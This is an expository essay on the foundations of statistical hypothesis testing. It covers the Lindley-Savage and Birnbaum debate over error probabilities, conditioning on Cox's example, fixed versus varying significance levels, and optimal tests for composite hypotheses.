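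The purpose of the paper was to distinguish slight incoherence from gross incoherence. Its measure comes from *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), by the same three statisticians, which divides the sure loss by the amount a player puts at risk. Dividing by the bookmaker's stake gives a rate of loss, and dividing by the gambler's gives a rate of profit. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) considers three events of which exactly one will occur. Suppose the bookmaker will pay 0.5 for a one-unit ticket on each. The bookmaker pays 1.5 for the three tickets and gets back 1, a sure loss of 0.5. The gambler puts up the other 1.5 of the stakes, so the gambler's rate of profit is one third. Prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 also add up to 1.5, but the gambler does better by selling only the first two tickets. The bookmaker then pays 1.3 and gets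 back at most 1, so the gambler makes at least 0.3 on a stake of 0.7, a rate of three sevenths.

The same calculation works for the ticket on H0. The scientist risks 0.74 by buying it at 0.74 and 0.56 by selling it at 0.44, and so is sure to lose 0.30 on a stake of 1.30, or 23%. Offering smaller changes in the cut-offs would move the prices towards 0.76 and 0.19 and the rate of loss towards 36%. If the hypotheses were 1 standard error apart on one instrument and 1.2 on the other, the highest rate would be only about 2%. A laboratory with instruments of similar precision therefore loses little by using one level for all of them.

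### Malinsky's version without bets

Scientists who use significance tests are not betting, and the philosopher Daniel Malinsky (2015) doubted that a theorem about bets gives them a reason to stop. His paper, *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, focused on the multipliers, which are the quantities in which the gambler takes each gamble. The theorem allows any quantities, and the proof that the scientist must lose relies on choosing them well. Malinsky asked what a multiplier could represent in a laboratory. It cannot be the number of times a scientist runs a test, because repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing, and nobody can run a test two and a half times. It could be the probability of running one test rather than another, but that raises again the disputed question of whether to condition on the outcome of Cox's coin. If the multipliers are only a mathematical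 device for measuring incoherence, the sure loss corresponds to nothing that happens to the scientist.

The objection holds for the rates of loss. We would have to multiply the table's two gambles by about 11 and 15 to turn them into one-unit tickets, and no laboratory procedure corresponds to that. But the losses in the table's last row need no multiplying, because they are sums of ordinary error probabilities.

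Malinsky built his replacement argument from such sums, without a gambler, a coin or a prior. Users of classical tests already prefer one test to another at a given sample size if its risk is no higher under either hypothesis and lower under one of them. (Risk here means expected loss, which is a multiple of α if H0 is true and of β if H1 is true.) Malinsky extended this principle to the total or average risk of a series of tests on samples of different sizes. A scientist who accepts the extension cannot also test at 5% every time, because some other set of tests has a lower total risk whichever hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, reports a similar result from decision theory, that using the same α at different sample sizes is "inadmissible", meaning that some other procedure is never worse and sometimes better.

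Malinsky added that physicists could adopt a coherent rule without specifying prior probabilities. This is true in a limited sense. They don't need priors to see that two unequal thresholds are wasteful, and any common threshold, whether 1 or 10, avoids that criticism. But they would need priors and losses to choose between 1 and 10. The argument therefore counts against using one significance level for every instrument, but it doesn't establish which threshold is right.

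### Conditioning as a reply

Defenders of error probabilities have had a reply to Cox's example for decades. The philosopher Deborah Mayo restated it in *66 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2024), beginning with a joke at the frequentist's expense. A woman tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She gets the bad scale, knows it, and still claims that her method of weighing is right 75% of the time. Mayo rejects the joke's assumption that a frequentist has to average over both scales. She argues that error probabilities refer to hypothetical repetitions, but that the statistician may choose which repetitions are relevant. When the aim is to interpret data, those are repetitions with the scale actually used.

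Mayo quotes a 2010 paper in which she and Cox argue that averaging treats the lucky investigator unfairly. Someone who happened to get the precise instrument would give up some of its information to rescue someone who got the imprecise one. The statistician Christian Hennig, a reader of Mayo's page, added that Neyman-Pearson theory looks for the best test, so nobody following it would toss a coin between two instruments when the better one was available. His point answers the coin toss case, but it doesn't help when the precise instrument is in another laboratory, or when one team could afford 16 times as many observations as another.

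Some Bayesians have argued that a frequentist who conditions on the instrument must also accept the likelihood principle, under which error probabilities no longer matter once the data are in. Their argument relies on a proof Allan Birnbaum published in 1962, which derives the likelihood principle from conditioning in cases like Cox's and another widely held principle. Mayo considers the proof circular, while Hennig thinks it is mathematically correct but irrelevant, because its assumptions already contain the conclusion. If either is right, a frequentist can condition on the instrument and still use error probabilities.

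Mayo is convincing about Cox's example, but her reply does not justify keeping the level constant. Conditioning requires the scientist to calculate α and β for the instrument actually used, and the common-threshold test meets that requirement. Its user can report error probabilities of 0.074 and 0.674 after using the imprecise instrument, and of 0.013 and 0.039 after using the precise one, without averaging over the two. Lehmann also combined conditioning with a changing level. In 1993, he suggested that in some problems the user might give up the nominal level and adjust α to the power attainable with the data at hand.

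A defender can also say, correctly, that an average over unrelated experiments means nothing to a person running only one of them. Someone who has only the imprecise instrument can choose a cut-off of 1.645 or 1.45, and neither is a mistake in itself, since each is a best test at its own level. But a field that makes 5% its standard is setting a rule for many experiments at once, and such a rule affects the totals. As Lehmann reports, Neyman pointed out that if many independent tests each have the same α, the share of true hypotheses they reject will be close to α in the long run, even if the tests are quite different. If a run of unrelated experiments gives α its meaning, it is difficult to call the β of the same run irrelevant.

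Using a 5% level on every instrument does guarantee that the overall rate of false rejections is at most 5%, however the true null hypotheses are divided between the instruments. The common threshold doesn't guarantee this. It gives an α of 7.4% on the imprecise instrument, so the overall rate exceeds 5% if more than about 61% of the true null hypotheses are tested there. But the guarantee only requires α to be at most 5% on each instrument. A laboratory could keep the 5% test on the imprecise instrument, which has a threshold of 3.1, and use that threshold on the precise one too. On the precise instrument, α would then fall from 5% to 1.1% and β would rise from 0.9% to 4.3%. By the standard the laboratory already applies to its imprecise instrument, this trade is worthwhile.

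Malinsky's argument also has a weakness that conditioning does not reveal. He calculates his total by assuming that the same hypothesis is true in every test. One scientist with two readings of the same quantity should normally combine them in a single test, so the assumption fits best when separate teams each draw a conclusion about the same question. Malinsky mentions the two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider that each announced a particle resembling the Higgs boson in 2012, in a field that has its own strict fixed level. When the tests concern unrelated hypotheses, there are four possibilities instead of two.

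| True on the imprecise instrument | True on the precise instrument | Expected errors, 5% on each | Expected errors, common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | H0 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| H1 | H1 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| H1 | H0 | 0.790 | 0.686 |
| H0 | H1 | 0.059 | 0.113 |

In the last row, the constant level does better. The common threshold still produces fewer errors on average if H0 is true equally often on both instruments, but the argument now depends on that modest assumption about prior probabilities. A constant level could even be the best policy for a laboratory whose prior-loss ratio was 3.1 for the questions it studied with the imprecise instrument and 0.24 for those it studied with the precise one. The ratios might well differ in that direction, since a laboratory may save its best instrument for effects that it already expects to find or most wants to avoid missing, but they would have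 to differ by a factor of 13.

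## A genetic linkage study and the argument from consistent preferences

Malinsky's argument shows that unequal thresholds are wasteful, but someone who runs only one experiment can still choose any of the best tests for any reason. Lindley and Savage tried to address this case. They start from a person's preferences among tests, without mentioning priors or losses, and conclude that anyone with consistent preferences must be minimising a weighted sum of the two error probabilities.

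In *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, Lindley (1977) says they developed the argument in 1955, partly in response to ideas he thought were Lehmann's about drawing indifference curves for α and β. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* describes a 1953 article in which Lindley had already studied tests that minimise a weighted sum of errors. Birnbaum, a critic of the argument, gave the fullest statement of it in his 1977 paper, where he formalised it to show that it doesn't apply to scientific research. *Synthese* printed several replies in the same issue.

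### From one judgement of equality to a full ranking

Each test is a point (α, β) in the unit square. A perfect test is at (0, 0), and a test that always rejects H0 is at (1, 0). An indifference line joins tests that a person considers equally good. If the person minimises expected loss, π0L0α + π1L1β, these lines are straight and parallel, and each contains all the tests with a given expected loss. The Lindley-Savage argument starts from preferences and derives the weighted sum from them, which requires two assumptions.

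- There are two different tests, P and P′, that are equivalent.
- If P and P′ are equivalent, then mixing each of them with the same third test R, in the same proportions, gives two tests that are also equivalent.

The user mixes P with R by letting a random device choose P with probability k and R otherwise. The mixture's error probabilities are weighted averages of those of P and R, so the mixture is the point kP + (1 − k)R on the line between P and R.

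Birnbaum saw no plausible objection to the first assumption. Everyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), and (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). If a test's two error probabilities rise gradually from 0 to 0.1, always staying equal, the test starts out better than (0, 0.1) and ends up worse. Unless the preference jumps abruptly, some test along the way is exactly as good as (0, 0.1).

The proof then has four steps.

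1. Take any point R on the edge of the square and any k between 0 and 1. Mixing P and P′ with R gives Q = kP + (1 − k)R and Q′ = kP′ + (1 − k)R, which are equivalent by the second assumption.
2. Subtracting gives Q′ − Q = k(P′ − P). R has dropped out, so the line from Q to Q′ is parallel to the line from P to P′.
3. Choosing P itself as the third test shows that P is equivalent to every mixture of P and P′, and so to every point between them. The same goes for Q and Q′.
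4. As k varies, the parallel segments fill the triangle with corners P, P′ and R. As R moves round the edge, the triangles fill the interior of the square. Segments on the same line overlap, so all the tests on that line are equivalent.

Someone who thought all tests equally good would also satisfy these assumptions. To exclude this case, we need only add that lowering one error probability without raising the other makes a test better. The lines must then slope downwards, and of any two lines, the one that crosses the diagonal α = β closer to (0, 0) contains the better tests. If β falls by w for each unit increase in α along a line, the person prefers the test with the smallest value of wα + β.

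A single judgement that two tests are equally good therefore fixes the whole ranking. If the doctor with the five-grade blood test thinks two of the available tests, (0.05, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.25), are equally good, the doctor is willing to accept an extra 0.15 of α to remove 0.25 of β, so w is 1.67. Both tests then score 0.58, while (0.01, 0.80) scores 0.82 and (0.50, 0.10) scores 0.93. A Bayesian with a prior-loss ratio of 1.67 would rank all four the same way.

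In a passage Birnbaum quotes, Savage told such people that each of them was "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". He called the Bayesian position "a natural completion, an overlooked step in the classical theory". The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives no rule for choosing among the best tests, and the argument from preferences was supposed to supply one. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) praised the Neyman-Pearson school for recognising that this choice is ultimately subjective once the user has excluded inferior tests. He thought that careful study of which tests are inferior leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

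A user who insists on a 5% level doesn't satisfy the assumptions. Suppose this user rules out any test with an α above 0.05 and otherwise considers only β. The tests (0.02, 0.30) and (0.05, 0.30) are then equivalent to this user. Mixing each half and half with (0.08, 0.10) gives (0.05, 0.20), which the user accepts, and (0.065, 0.20), which the user rules out. The user's preferences also jump in the way Birnbaum found implausible, because (0.05, 0.05) is better than (0, 0.1) but (0.051, 0.051) is worse than (0, 0.1).

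The mixing assumption is compelling for a lamp manufacturer. Suppose two inspection rules are equally good, and the manufacturer will toss a coin, using one of them on heads and some third rule on tails. It can hardly matter which of the two is used on heads. Someone who judges a test by the larger of its two error probabilities would disagree. That person ranks tests with error probabilities (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) as equal but would rather toss a coin between them, which gives (0.05, 0.05). After the toss, however, the person has to use one of the two tests they considered worse than tossing, and has just as good a reason to toss again.

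### The geneticist's preferences

Birnbaum did not dispute the argument as applied to literal decisions, such as whether to ship a batch of lamps. His counterexample comes from research on genetic linkage, the tendency of genes on the same chromosome to be inherited together. Earlier studies have produced strong but inconclusive evidence for the positions of all but one of the genes that control certain immune reactions. The remaining gene is on chromosome 1 under H0 and chromosome 2 under H1.

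The geneticist considers a balanced test, (0.05, 0.05), and two lopsided ones, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The test (0.1, 0) always rejects H0 if the gene is on chromosome 2, so a failure to reject H0 proves that the gene is on chromosome 1. A rejection is less convincing, because it happens 10% of the time when the gene is on chromosome 1. Each lopsided test therefore produces either proof or fairly weak evidence, while the balanced test always produces strong evidence for one of the chromosomes.

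Birnbaum would prefer the balanced test here, so that the whole chromosome map would rest on consistently strong evidence. By symmetry, he would rank the two lopsided tests as equal. But the balanced test, (0.05, 0.05), is exactly halfway between them, so the mixing assumption requires all three to be equivalent. If the evidence about the other genes were already conclusive, he might instead prefer either lopsided test for the chance of completing the map with proof. His indifference lines would curve away from (0, 0) in the first case and towards it in the second.

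Birnbaum's defence of these preferences depends on two ways of reading a test. On the behavioural reading, the result is an action, and on the evidential reading, it is a statement about how strongly the data support a hypothesis. He credits Bernard Norton with summing up the difference as "decide to" and "decide that". A batch of lamps reaches the market in the same way whatever rule the manufacturer used, but a geneticist who reports only "reject H0" has left out part of the result. The full report includes α and β, and Birnbaum interpreted several such reports:

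| Hypothesis the test favours | α, β | Birnbaum's description of the evidence | Likelihood ratio of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0, 0.2 | conclusive | infinite |
| H1 | 0.01, 0.2 | very strong | 80 |
| H1 | 0.06, 0.08 | strong | 15 |
| H0 | 0.06, 0.08 | strong | 12 |
| H0 | 0, 0.2 | weak | 5 |
| Either | 0.5, 0.5 | worthless | 1 |

The last column, which is not Birnbaum's, gives the probability of the report if the favoured hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other one is. This ratio is (1 − β)/α when the test favours H1 and (1 − α)/β when it favours H0. Birnbaum's descriptions follow this ratio closely. On the same scale, the balanced test always gives evidence of 19 to 1, while a lopsided test gives either proof or evidence of 10 to 1.

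The same data can serve both purposes. Birnbaum mentions a family receiving genetic counselling, for whom a newly discovered linkage may bear on whether to have another child. The discovery also supports a scientific conclusion about the chromosome map. Birnbaum found both interpretations in Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper. Commenting on a draft of Birnbaum's article in 1974, Pearson wrote that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s "would have been what you term evidential". The mathematics had suggested a behavioural interpretation, and Pearson complained that people had concentrated on it "to an absurd extent often".

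### Why a coin toss is different for evidence

Suppose the geneticist tosses a coin to choose between the lopsided tests. The whole procedure has error probabilities of (0.05, 0.05), the same as the balanced test. But the geneticist knows which test the coin selected, so the result is still either proof or fairly weak evidence. The toss is as good as the lopsided tests, since it always leads to one of them. If the geneticist prefers those tests to the balanced one, and if only the pair (0.05, 0.05) matters, then the toss is both better than the balanced test and equivalent to it. Birnbaum traced this contradiction to a change in how results were interpreted. The preference was about evidence, but the calculation of 0.05 counted every rejection of H0 as the same event, whether or not it was proof.

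Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, argued that an experimenter who knows which test the coin selected has something as good as that test. An experimenter who learns only that the procedure rejected H0 has weaker information than a proof would have given, but Kyburg could see no scientific point in arranging things that way. He also described a scientist who actually has to choose between such tests to find the genotype of an insect from a species that breeds only once. A mate from strain A or strain B may settle the question completely, with the error probabilities of a lopsided test, while a mate from strain C gives those of the balanced test. Kyburg thought that A or B seemed scientifically preferable, although he could imagine circumstances that favoured C.

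Kyburg then asked whether "epistemic utility", the value of reaching true conclusions and avoiding false ones, could save the mixing assumption. If each false rejection counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss equals the error probability, and expected losses can always be mixed. But Birnbaum's preferences remain just as persuasive, so Kyburg concluded that error probabilities are not expected losses of this kind. He also claimed that no notion of epistemic utility could reconcile the scientific use of statistics with the commercial one.

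That goes too far, because the geneticist may value the strength of the evidence as well as the truth of the conclusion. Suppose both chromosomes are equally probable. All three tests then point to the wrong one 5% of the time. The balanced test always gives strong evidence, while a lopsided test gives proof 45% of the time and weaker evidence 55% of the time. If strong evidence is worth one unit and weaker evidence nothing, the balanced test has the higher expected value when proof is worth less than about 2.2 units, and a lopsided test does when proof is worth more. A geneticist can therefore have either of Birnbaum's preferences and still maximise expected value, since that value depends partly on the strength of the evidence, which the two error probabilities leave out.

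A further problem with preferring the balanced test is that it implies the geneticist can gain by forgetting information. Suppose the geneticist tosses a coin to choose between the lopsided tests, runs the chosen test, and then forgets which one it was. The remaining report has exactly the properties of the balanced test, which the geneticist prefers. Forgetting might make sense to someone who values a map with evidence of uniform strength for its own sake, but someone who wants evidence in order to learn, or to act on it later, cannot gain by discarding information. The preference for a lopsided test does not have this consequence, so it is the better counterexample.

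### The replies to Birnbaum

Lindley also objected to the preference for the balanced test. In his example, the data can take three values. One proves H0, another proves H1, and the middle one has a probability of 0.1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't help decide between them. Rejecting H0 on the middle value gives (0.1, 0), and not rejecting gives (0, 0.1). The only way to get (0.05, 0.05) is to toss a coin whenever the middle value occurs. Lindley was surprised that Birnbaum would prefer evidence that depends on an irrelevant coin toss.

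A continuous version shows how little a report of equal error probabilities may mean. Under H0, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and under H1, anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9. A test that rejects H0 above 0.95 has error probabilities of (0.05, 0.05), which Birnbaum said would guarantee strong evidence. But a measurement of 0.99 is equally probable under both hypotheses, and it leads to the same report as a measurement of 1.01, which proves H1 because it is impossible under H0. Lindley pointed out that α and β are available before the experiment, so the data determine only whether the report is "reject H0" or "reject H1".

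Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, made a similar complaint about more ordinary data. Suppose an observation has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 under H0 and 2.96 under H1. An observation of 1.555 barely leads to rejection of H0 in a test with error probabilities of 0.06 and 0.08. Birnbaum calls such a rejection strong evidence, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. If the means are 0 and 5, the experiment is extremely powerful, but an observation of 2.5 is still useless for telling them apart, an outcome Pratt called "a bust".

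The figures in the earlier table are consistent with Pratt's. A reader who knows only that the test rejected H0 can treat the report as evidence of 15 to 1, because most rejections come from observations well above the cut-off. A scientist who has seen the observation, 1.555, knows that it was not well above the cut-off and should use the figure of 1.25 instead.

Pratt also tried to reduce to absurdity the idea that α and β alone express the evidence. He took Lindley's middle value, gave it probability p0 under H0 and p1 under H1, and attached a random number unrelated to either hypothesis. Depending on that number, the observed error probabilities can be any point on the line between (p0, 0) and (0, p1), although the evidence stays the same. If equal pairs (α, β) always meant equal evidence, whatever the experiment, then all the points on any two such lines that cross would represent the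 same evidence. Suitable experiments can connect any two points with α + β below 1 in this way, so all useful tests would supply equal evidence. Pratt expected many readers to reject this argument and didn't rest his other objections on it.

Birnbaum, who died before the issue appeared, had included a partial remedy in his own paper. He combined the tests (0.01, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.01) into one with three possible reports: strong evidence for H1, weak or neutral evidence, and strong evidence for H0. Whichever hypothesis is true, the combined test has a 1% chance of reporting strong evidence for the wrong one and a 4% chance of giving the neutral report. A three-way report would also deal with Lindley's examples, where the middle results belong in the neutral category. Birnbaum admitted that the choice of categories was still ad hoc, since a statistician could just as well use four. If we keep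 adding categories, the report approaches the likelihood ratio.

Birnbaum valued error probabilities because they limit how often a method produces misleading evidence. Pratt noted that likelihood ratios also offer some protection against this. For two simple hypotheses, when H0 is true, the probability of a ratio of k or more in favour of H1 is at most 1/k.

Pratt also objected to how Birnbaum avoided the Lindley-Savage argument. If scientists are not really choosing between two actions, Pratt argued, then a theory built on the errors of such choices gives little support to the way they use tests. Pratt is partly right. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still identifies the yes-or-no report with the smallest β for a given α, and Birnbaum thought that reducing both errors was a sensible aim whether or not a test is a choice between actions. But the lemma gives no reason for reducing the data to yes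 or no.

C. A. B. Smith, a Bayesian geneticist and statistician, was less interested in defending the Lindley-Savage argument. In *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (1977), he described it as "a kind of missionary effort" by Savage to persuade followers of Neyman and Pearson that they already agreed with him. He took its premise to be that the strength of conviction produced by a test depends only on α and β. On this reading, Birnbaum's geneticist dropped the premise by using the information about which test the coin selected, and so did not refute the argument. Smith thought the premise hardly tenable anyway, because one significant result can be borderline and another overwhelming. Lindley agreed with Smith that the argument was irrelevant. He thought the general case for coherent preferences was much more useful, since it does not begin by assuming that error rates are the right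 thing to compare.

Smith offered a different argument for the evidential reading. He imagined a statistician, Stella, who uses any method she likes. After result A she draws the conclusion she would prefer if H0 is true, and after result B the conclusion she would prefer if H1 is true. Suppose that A has the higher likelihood ratio in favour of H1. Over many similar problems, she would do better under both hypotheses if she swapped the two conclusions. Her conclusions should therefore follow the order of the likelihood ratios. This argument doesn't require anyone to choose a conclusion by tossing a coin, so Birnbaum's objection doesn't apply. It also establishes less, because it doesn't determine how high the ratio should be before Stella changes her conclusion.

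To get further, Smith needed "randomized conclusions", and he recognised the problem that a person cannot honestly toss a coin to decide what the evidence shows, as they can to decide what to do. He replied that people could at least imagine reaching a different conclusion, and that a theory of inference very different from the theory of decision would be hard to explain, since actions often reveal beliefs. This makes a parallel between the two theories plausible, but it doesn't prove that the value of evidence follows the straight lines in the square.

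### What the slope reveals

Even for actions, the argument assumes that people can rank every pair of tests. In 1961 Smith showed that a very similar theory is possible without this assumption, though he reported that A. Runnalls had criticised his work in detail. Runnalls continued the debate in *Difficulties of the Lindley-Savage argument* (*Synthese*, 1978), which cites Smith's theory along with Arthur Dempster's work on upper and lower probabilities. Birnbaum's case for the first assumption relies on complete rankings. As the test moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), there may be a long stretch in which the person cannot say whether it is better or worse than (0, 0.1). That is different from judging the two tests equal, and the proof needs a pair judged equal to begin.

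Kyburg dealt with this by allowing a range of slopes. If the available evidence limits the prior probability of H0 only to an interval, each value in the interval gives its own set of parallel lines, and the acceptable tests are those that are best for at least one value. The lamp manufacturer with only rough figures for priors and losses was in this position. Kyburg thought logic could go no further. Someone making a practical decision could then use another principle, such as a limit on α, to choose among the acceptable tests. On this view, a conventional level can settle a choice that the priors and losses leave open, but it cannot justify a test outside the acceptable range.

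When the lines are parallel, their shared slope corresponds to a prior-loss ratio. As with the two doctors who could arrive at the same threshold, an observer cannot tell how much of the ratio comes from beliefs and how much from values. Birnbaum added that an investigator might be indifferent between two tests without having used prior probabilities or losses. Savage could say only that such an investigator's preferences were indistinguishable from a Bayesian's, a standard Birnbaum regarded as part of Savage's behaviourism.

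An observer has to know the losses to recover a person's beliefs from the slope. If both errors cost the same sum of money, the slope equals π0/π1 and reveals the person's prior probabilities. A lamp factory's accounts may provide the losses, but there is no comparable record for putting a gene on the wrong chromosome. A geneticist who advises a family and also writes for a journal may use a different slope for each, even with the same belief about where the gene is, because the errors have different consequences.

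## Comparing two event rates: hypotheses that cover many values

In Birnbaum's example, a gene is on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2, and each hypothesis determines the probability of every result. Most hypotheses people want to test are composite, meaning that they allow more than one value. "The new machine breaks down more often than the old one" covers both slight and huge differences, and doesn't specify how often either machine breaks down. A test then has a different α for each value that H0 allows and a different β for each value that H1 allows. Anyone who wants to cap α, or to minimise a weighted sum of α and β, must first choose which of these error rates to use.

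### A cut-off that is best against every bad batch

Suppose the lamp manufacturer's H0 is now that at most 4% of a batch is defective, and H1 is that at least 10% is. If the manufacturer withholds every batch with three or more defective lamps in a sample of 25, the probability of withholding a batch depends on the fraction of it that is defective.

| Fraction defective | Probability of withholding |
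|---|---|
| 2% | 0.013 |
| 4% | 0.076 |
| 7% | 0.253 |
| 10% | 0.463 |
| 15% | 0.746 |
| 20% | 0.902 |

The probability of rejecting H0 rises steadily, so α is highest at 4% and β is highest at 10%. If the limits on α and β hold at these two values, they hold at all the others. The classical convention defines the significance level as the highest α that H0 allows, so it needs only one calculation, at 4%.

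For any two fractions defective, as for 4% and 10%, each extra defective in the sample raises the likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test uses a cut-off on the count. The cut-off depends only on α and the 4% boundary, so a rule that is best against batches with 10% defective is also best against batches with 15% or 20%. In their standard textbook, *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, Lehmann and Romano call such a test uniformly most powerful.

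They also prove a result that requires no significance level. It assumes only that shipping is cheaper than withholding below some fraction defective and more expensive above it. For any rule, some cut-off rule (perhaps with a random draw at the cut-off) then has an expected loss that is no higher, whatever the fraction defective. The manufacturer can therefore consider only cut-off rules, even without a prior or exact knowledge of the losses.

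A Bayesian manufacturer chooses the cut-off by weighing each fraction separately. Suppose, as before, that batches contain 1,000 lamps and sorting costs 7 cents a lamp, and that the factory's records show four kinds of batch.

| Fraction defective | Share of batches | Loss from the wrong decision (dollars) | Share × loss | Probability of 2 defectives | Probability of 3 defectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
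| 2% | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 0.188 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 0.161 | 0.217 |

The manufacturer multiplies each "share × loss" by the probability of the observed count, then compares the total for the good batches with the total for the bad ones. With two defectives, the totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the manufacturer should ship, but the margin is small. With three, they are 0.8 and 3.1, so the manufacturer should withhold. The method can also include the batches between 4% and 10% that the two hypotheses leave out. A batch at the break-even quality of 7% would have a weight of zero.

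Lehmann and Romano agree that losses usually vary in this way and that wrongly accepting H0 does more harm the further the truth is from H0. They deliberately leave this out because they prefer the simple notion of an error to a loss function that "in practice one does not know".

### Alternatives on both sides

The lamp problem is easy because all the bad batches lie on the same side of the good ones. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson considered a normal population with a known standard deviation, where H0 gives the mean a particular value and the true mean might be higher or lower. Let z be the sample mean minus that value, measured in standard errors. A test that rejects H0 when z exceeds 1.645 has an α of 5%. Its power is 64% if the true mean is 2 standard errors above the H0 value, but only about 0.01% if it is 2 standard errors below. For the test that rejects when z is below −1.645, these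 powers are swapped. Each is the most powerful 5% test on its own side, so no single test is best on both. The usual compromise rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and has a power of 52% when the true mean is 2 standard errors away on either side.

Neyman and Pearson didn't expect this to cause difficulty in practice. They suggested looking at which side of H0 the sample mean fell on and testing against the alternatives on that side. But testing at 5% on whichever side the mean falls rejects a true H0 10% of the time, so an overall level of 5% still requires cut-offs of about 1.96.

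More generally, they proposed comparing the probability of the data under H0 with the highest probability of the data under any admissible alternative. They called the resulting region a compromise, because it contains part of the best region against each alternative. They wrote that if some alternatives were more probable beforehand, one might want a region that favoured those, and that exact priors would in theory determine such a region. But they doubted the value of combining the prior probabilities of hypotheses with the probabilities of the data under them. They wanted the user to consider vague prior opinions outside the test, when making the final judgement.

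Later theorists added the condition that a test be unbiased, meaning that its power is at least α against every alternative. An unbiased test is therefore never more likely to reject H0 when H0 is true than when it is false. This condition excludes both one-sided tests in the example. Among unbiased 5% tests, the symmetric one is the most powerful against every alternative.

The condition can exclude a test that someone has good reason to use. Suppose a chemist thinks that contamination is nine times as likely to raise a mean by 2 standard errors as to lower it by 2. If the chemist weights the two alternatives accordingly and keeps the likelihood-ratio threshold of 3.4 that the symmetric test implies with equal weights, the best test rejects H0 when z is above 1.67 or below −2.76. Its α is still about 5%, and its average power with the chemist's weights is 59%, compared with 52% for the symmetric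 test. However, the test is biased, because it rejects H0 only 2.7% of the time, less than α, when the true mean is half a standard error too low. The chemist did not expect so small a deviation and may not care about missing it.

Unbiasedness therefore treats alternatives even-handedly when there may be no reason to do so. In *Significance Level and Power*, Lehmann wrote that unbiasedness and a related condition on nuisance parameters "are not inherent in the problem but are imposed, at least in part", to make it easier to solve.

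### Turning a composite hypothesis into a simple one

A single best test always exists if the user first averages each hypothesis. Give every value θ that H0 allows a weight w0(θ), with the weights adding up to 1, and let

f̄0(x) = ∫ f(x|θ) w0(θ) dθ

be the average probability of the result x. This average fixes the probability of every result, so it is a simple hypothesis. Do the same for H1, with weights w1(θ), to get f̄1(x). The Neyman-Pearson lemma then applies to the two averages.

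Classical statisticians use this device without believing in the weights. Lehmann and Romano look for the weights on H0 that make a given alternative hardest to detect, which they call the least favourable distribution. Suppose the most powerful 5% test of the averaged H0 also has an α of at most 5% at every separate value. Any other test that meets this limit at every value also meets it on average, so it cannot have more power. The first test is therefore the most powerful one for the original composite hypothesis. With the lamps, the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on batches with exactly 4% defective, the good batches that look most like bad ones. If H1 is also composite, the user looks for a pair of distributions, one for each hypothesis, and gets the test with the highest guaranteed power. With the lamps, one distribution puts all its weight on 4% and the other on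 10%.

The argument also works when H0 covers far more than one unknown number. Suppose the manufacturer records how long each lamp burns, counts a lamp as defective if it fails before a stated time, and knows nothing about the distribution of lifetimes. Lehmann and Romano show that the best test still uses only the number of defectives. For any particular bad batch, the least favourable good batch has fewer defectives, but its defective lamps have the same distribution of lifetimes as the bad batch's defective lamps, and its sound lamps the same distribution as the bad batch's sound lamps. Once the defectives are counted, the exact lifetimes therefore don't help to tell the two batches apart.

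In another of their examples, the ceiling makes the reading useless to the tester. H0 is that a single reading has a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown centre, and H1 is that it has a larger standard deviation, say 3, around zero. We can produce a reading under H1 by drawing the centre at random from a suitable normal distribution and then drawing a reading with a standard deviation of 1 around that centre. H1 is therefore an average of the distributions in H0, so a test with an α of at most 5% at every centre also rejects H0 at most 5% of the time under H1, which is no better than ignoring the reading and rejecting H0 at random 5% of the time.

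Bayesians choose the weights to represent prior probabilities instead. Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, extend DeGroot's proposal to minimise a weighted sum of errors from simple hypotheses to composite ones. They define average error probabilities

ᾱ = ∫ α(θ) w0(θ) dθ and β̄ = ∫ β(θ) w1(θ) dθ,

and look for the test that minimises aᾱ + bβ̄, where a and b are positive constants. Let R be the set of results on which the test rejects H0. If we change the order of averaging, so that the average over θ comes first, ᾱ becomes the total of f̄0(x) over R, and β̄ becomes 1 minus the total of f̄1(x) over R. The weighted sum is then

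aᾱ + bβ̄ = b + Σ [a f̄0(x) − b f̄1(x)], summed over the results in R.

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. As with simple hypotheses, the best test treats each result separately. It rejects H0 when the bracket is negative, which is to say when

f̄1(x)/f̄0(x) > a/b.

When the weights are prior probabilities within each hypothesis, this ratio of averaged likelihoods is the Bayes factor. If the losses are the same for all values within a hypothesis, a is π0L0, b is π1L1, and the threshold is the prior-loss ratio, as for simple hypotheses. If the losses vary, the user can include them in the weights. In the table of lamp batches, a is 29, the sum of "share × loss" for the good batches, and b is 14.

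Pericchi and Pereira say that their approach gives "an optimal theory in complete generality" and that the classical theory does not. They are right about their own approach. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the distributions, the number of parameters or the side on which the alternatives lie. With proper weights, meaning weights that add up to 1, the result therefore holds unchanged for two-sided alternatives and nuisance parameters.

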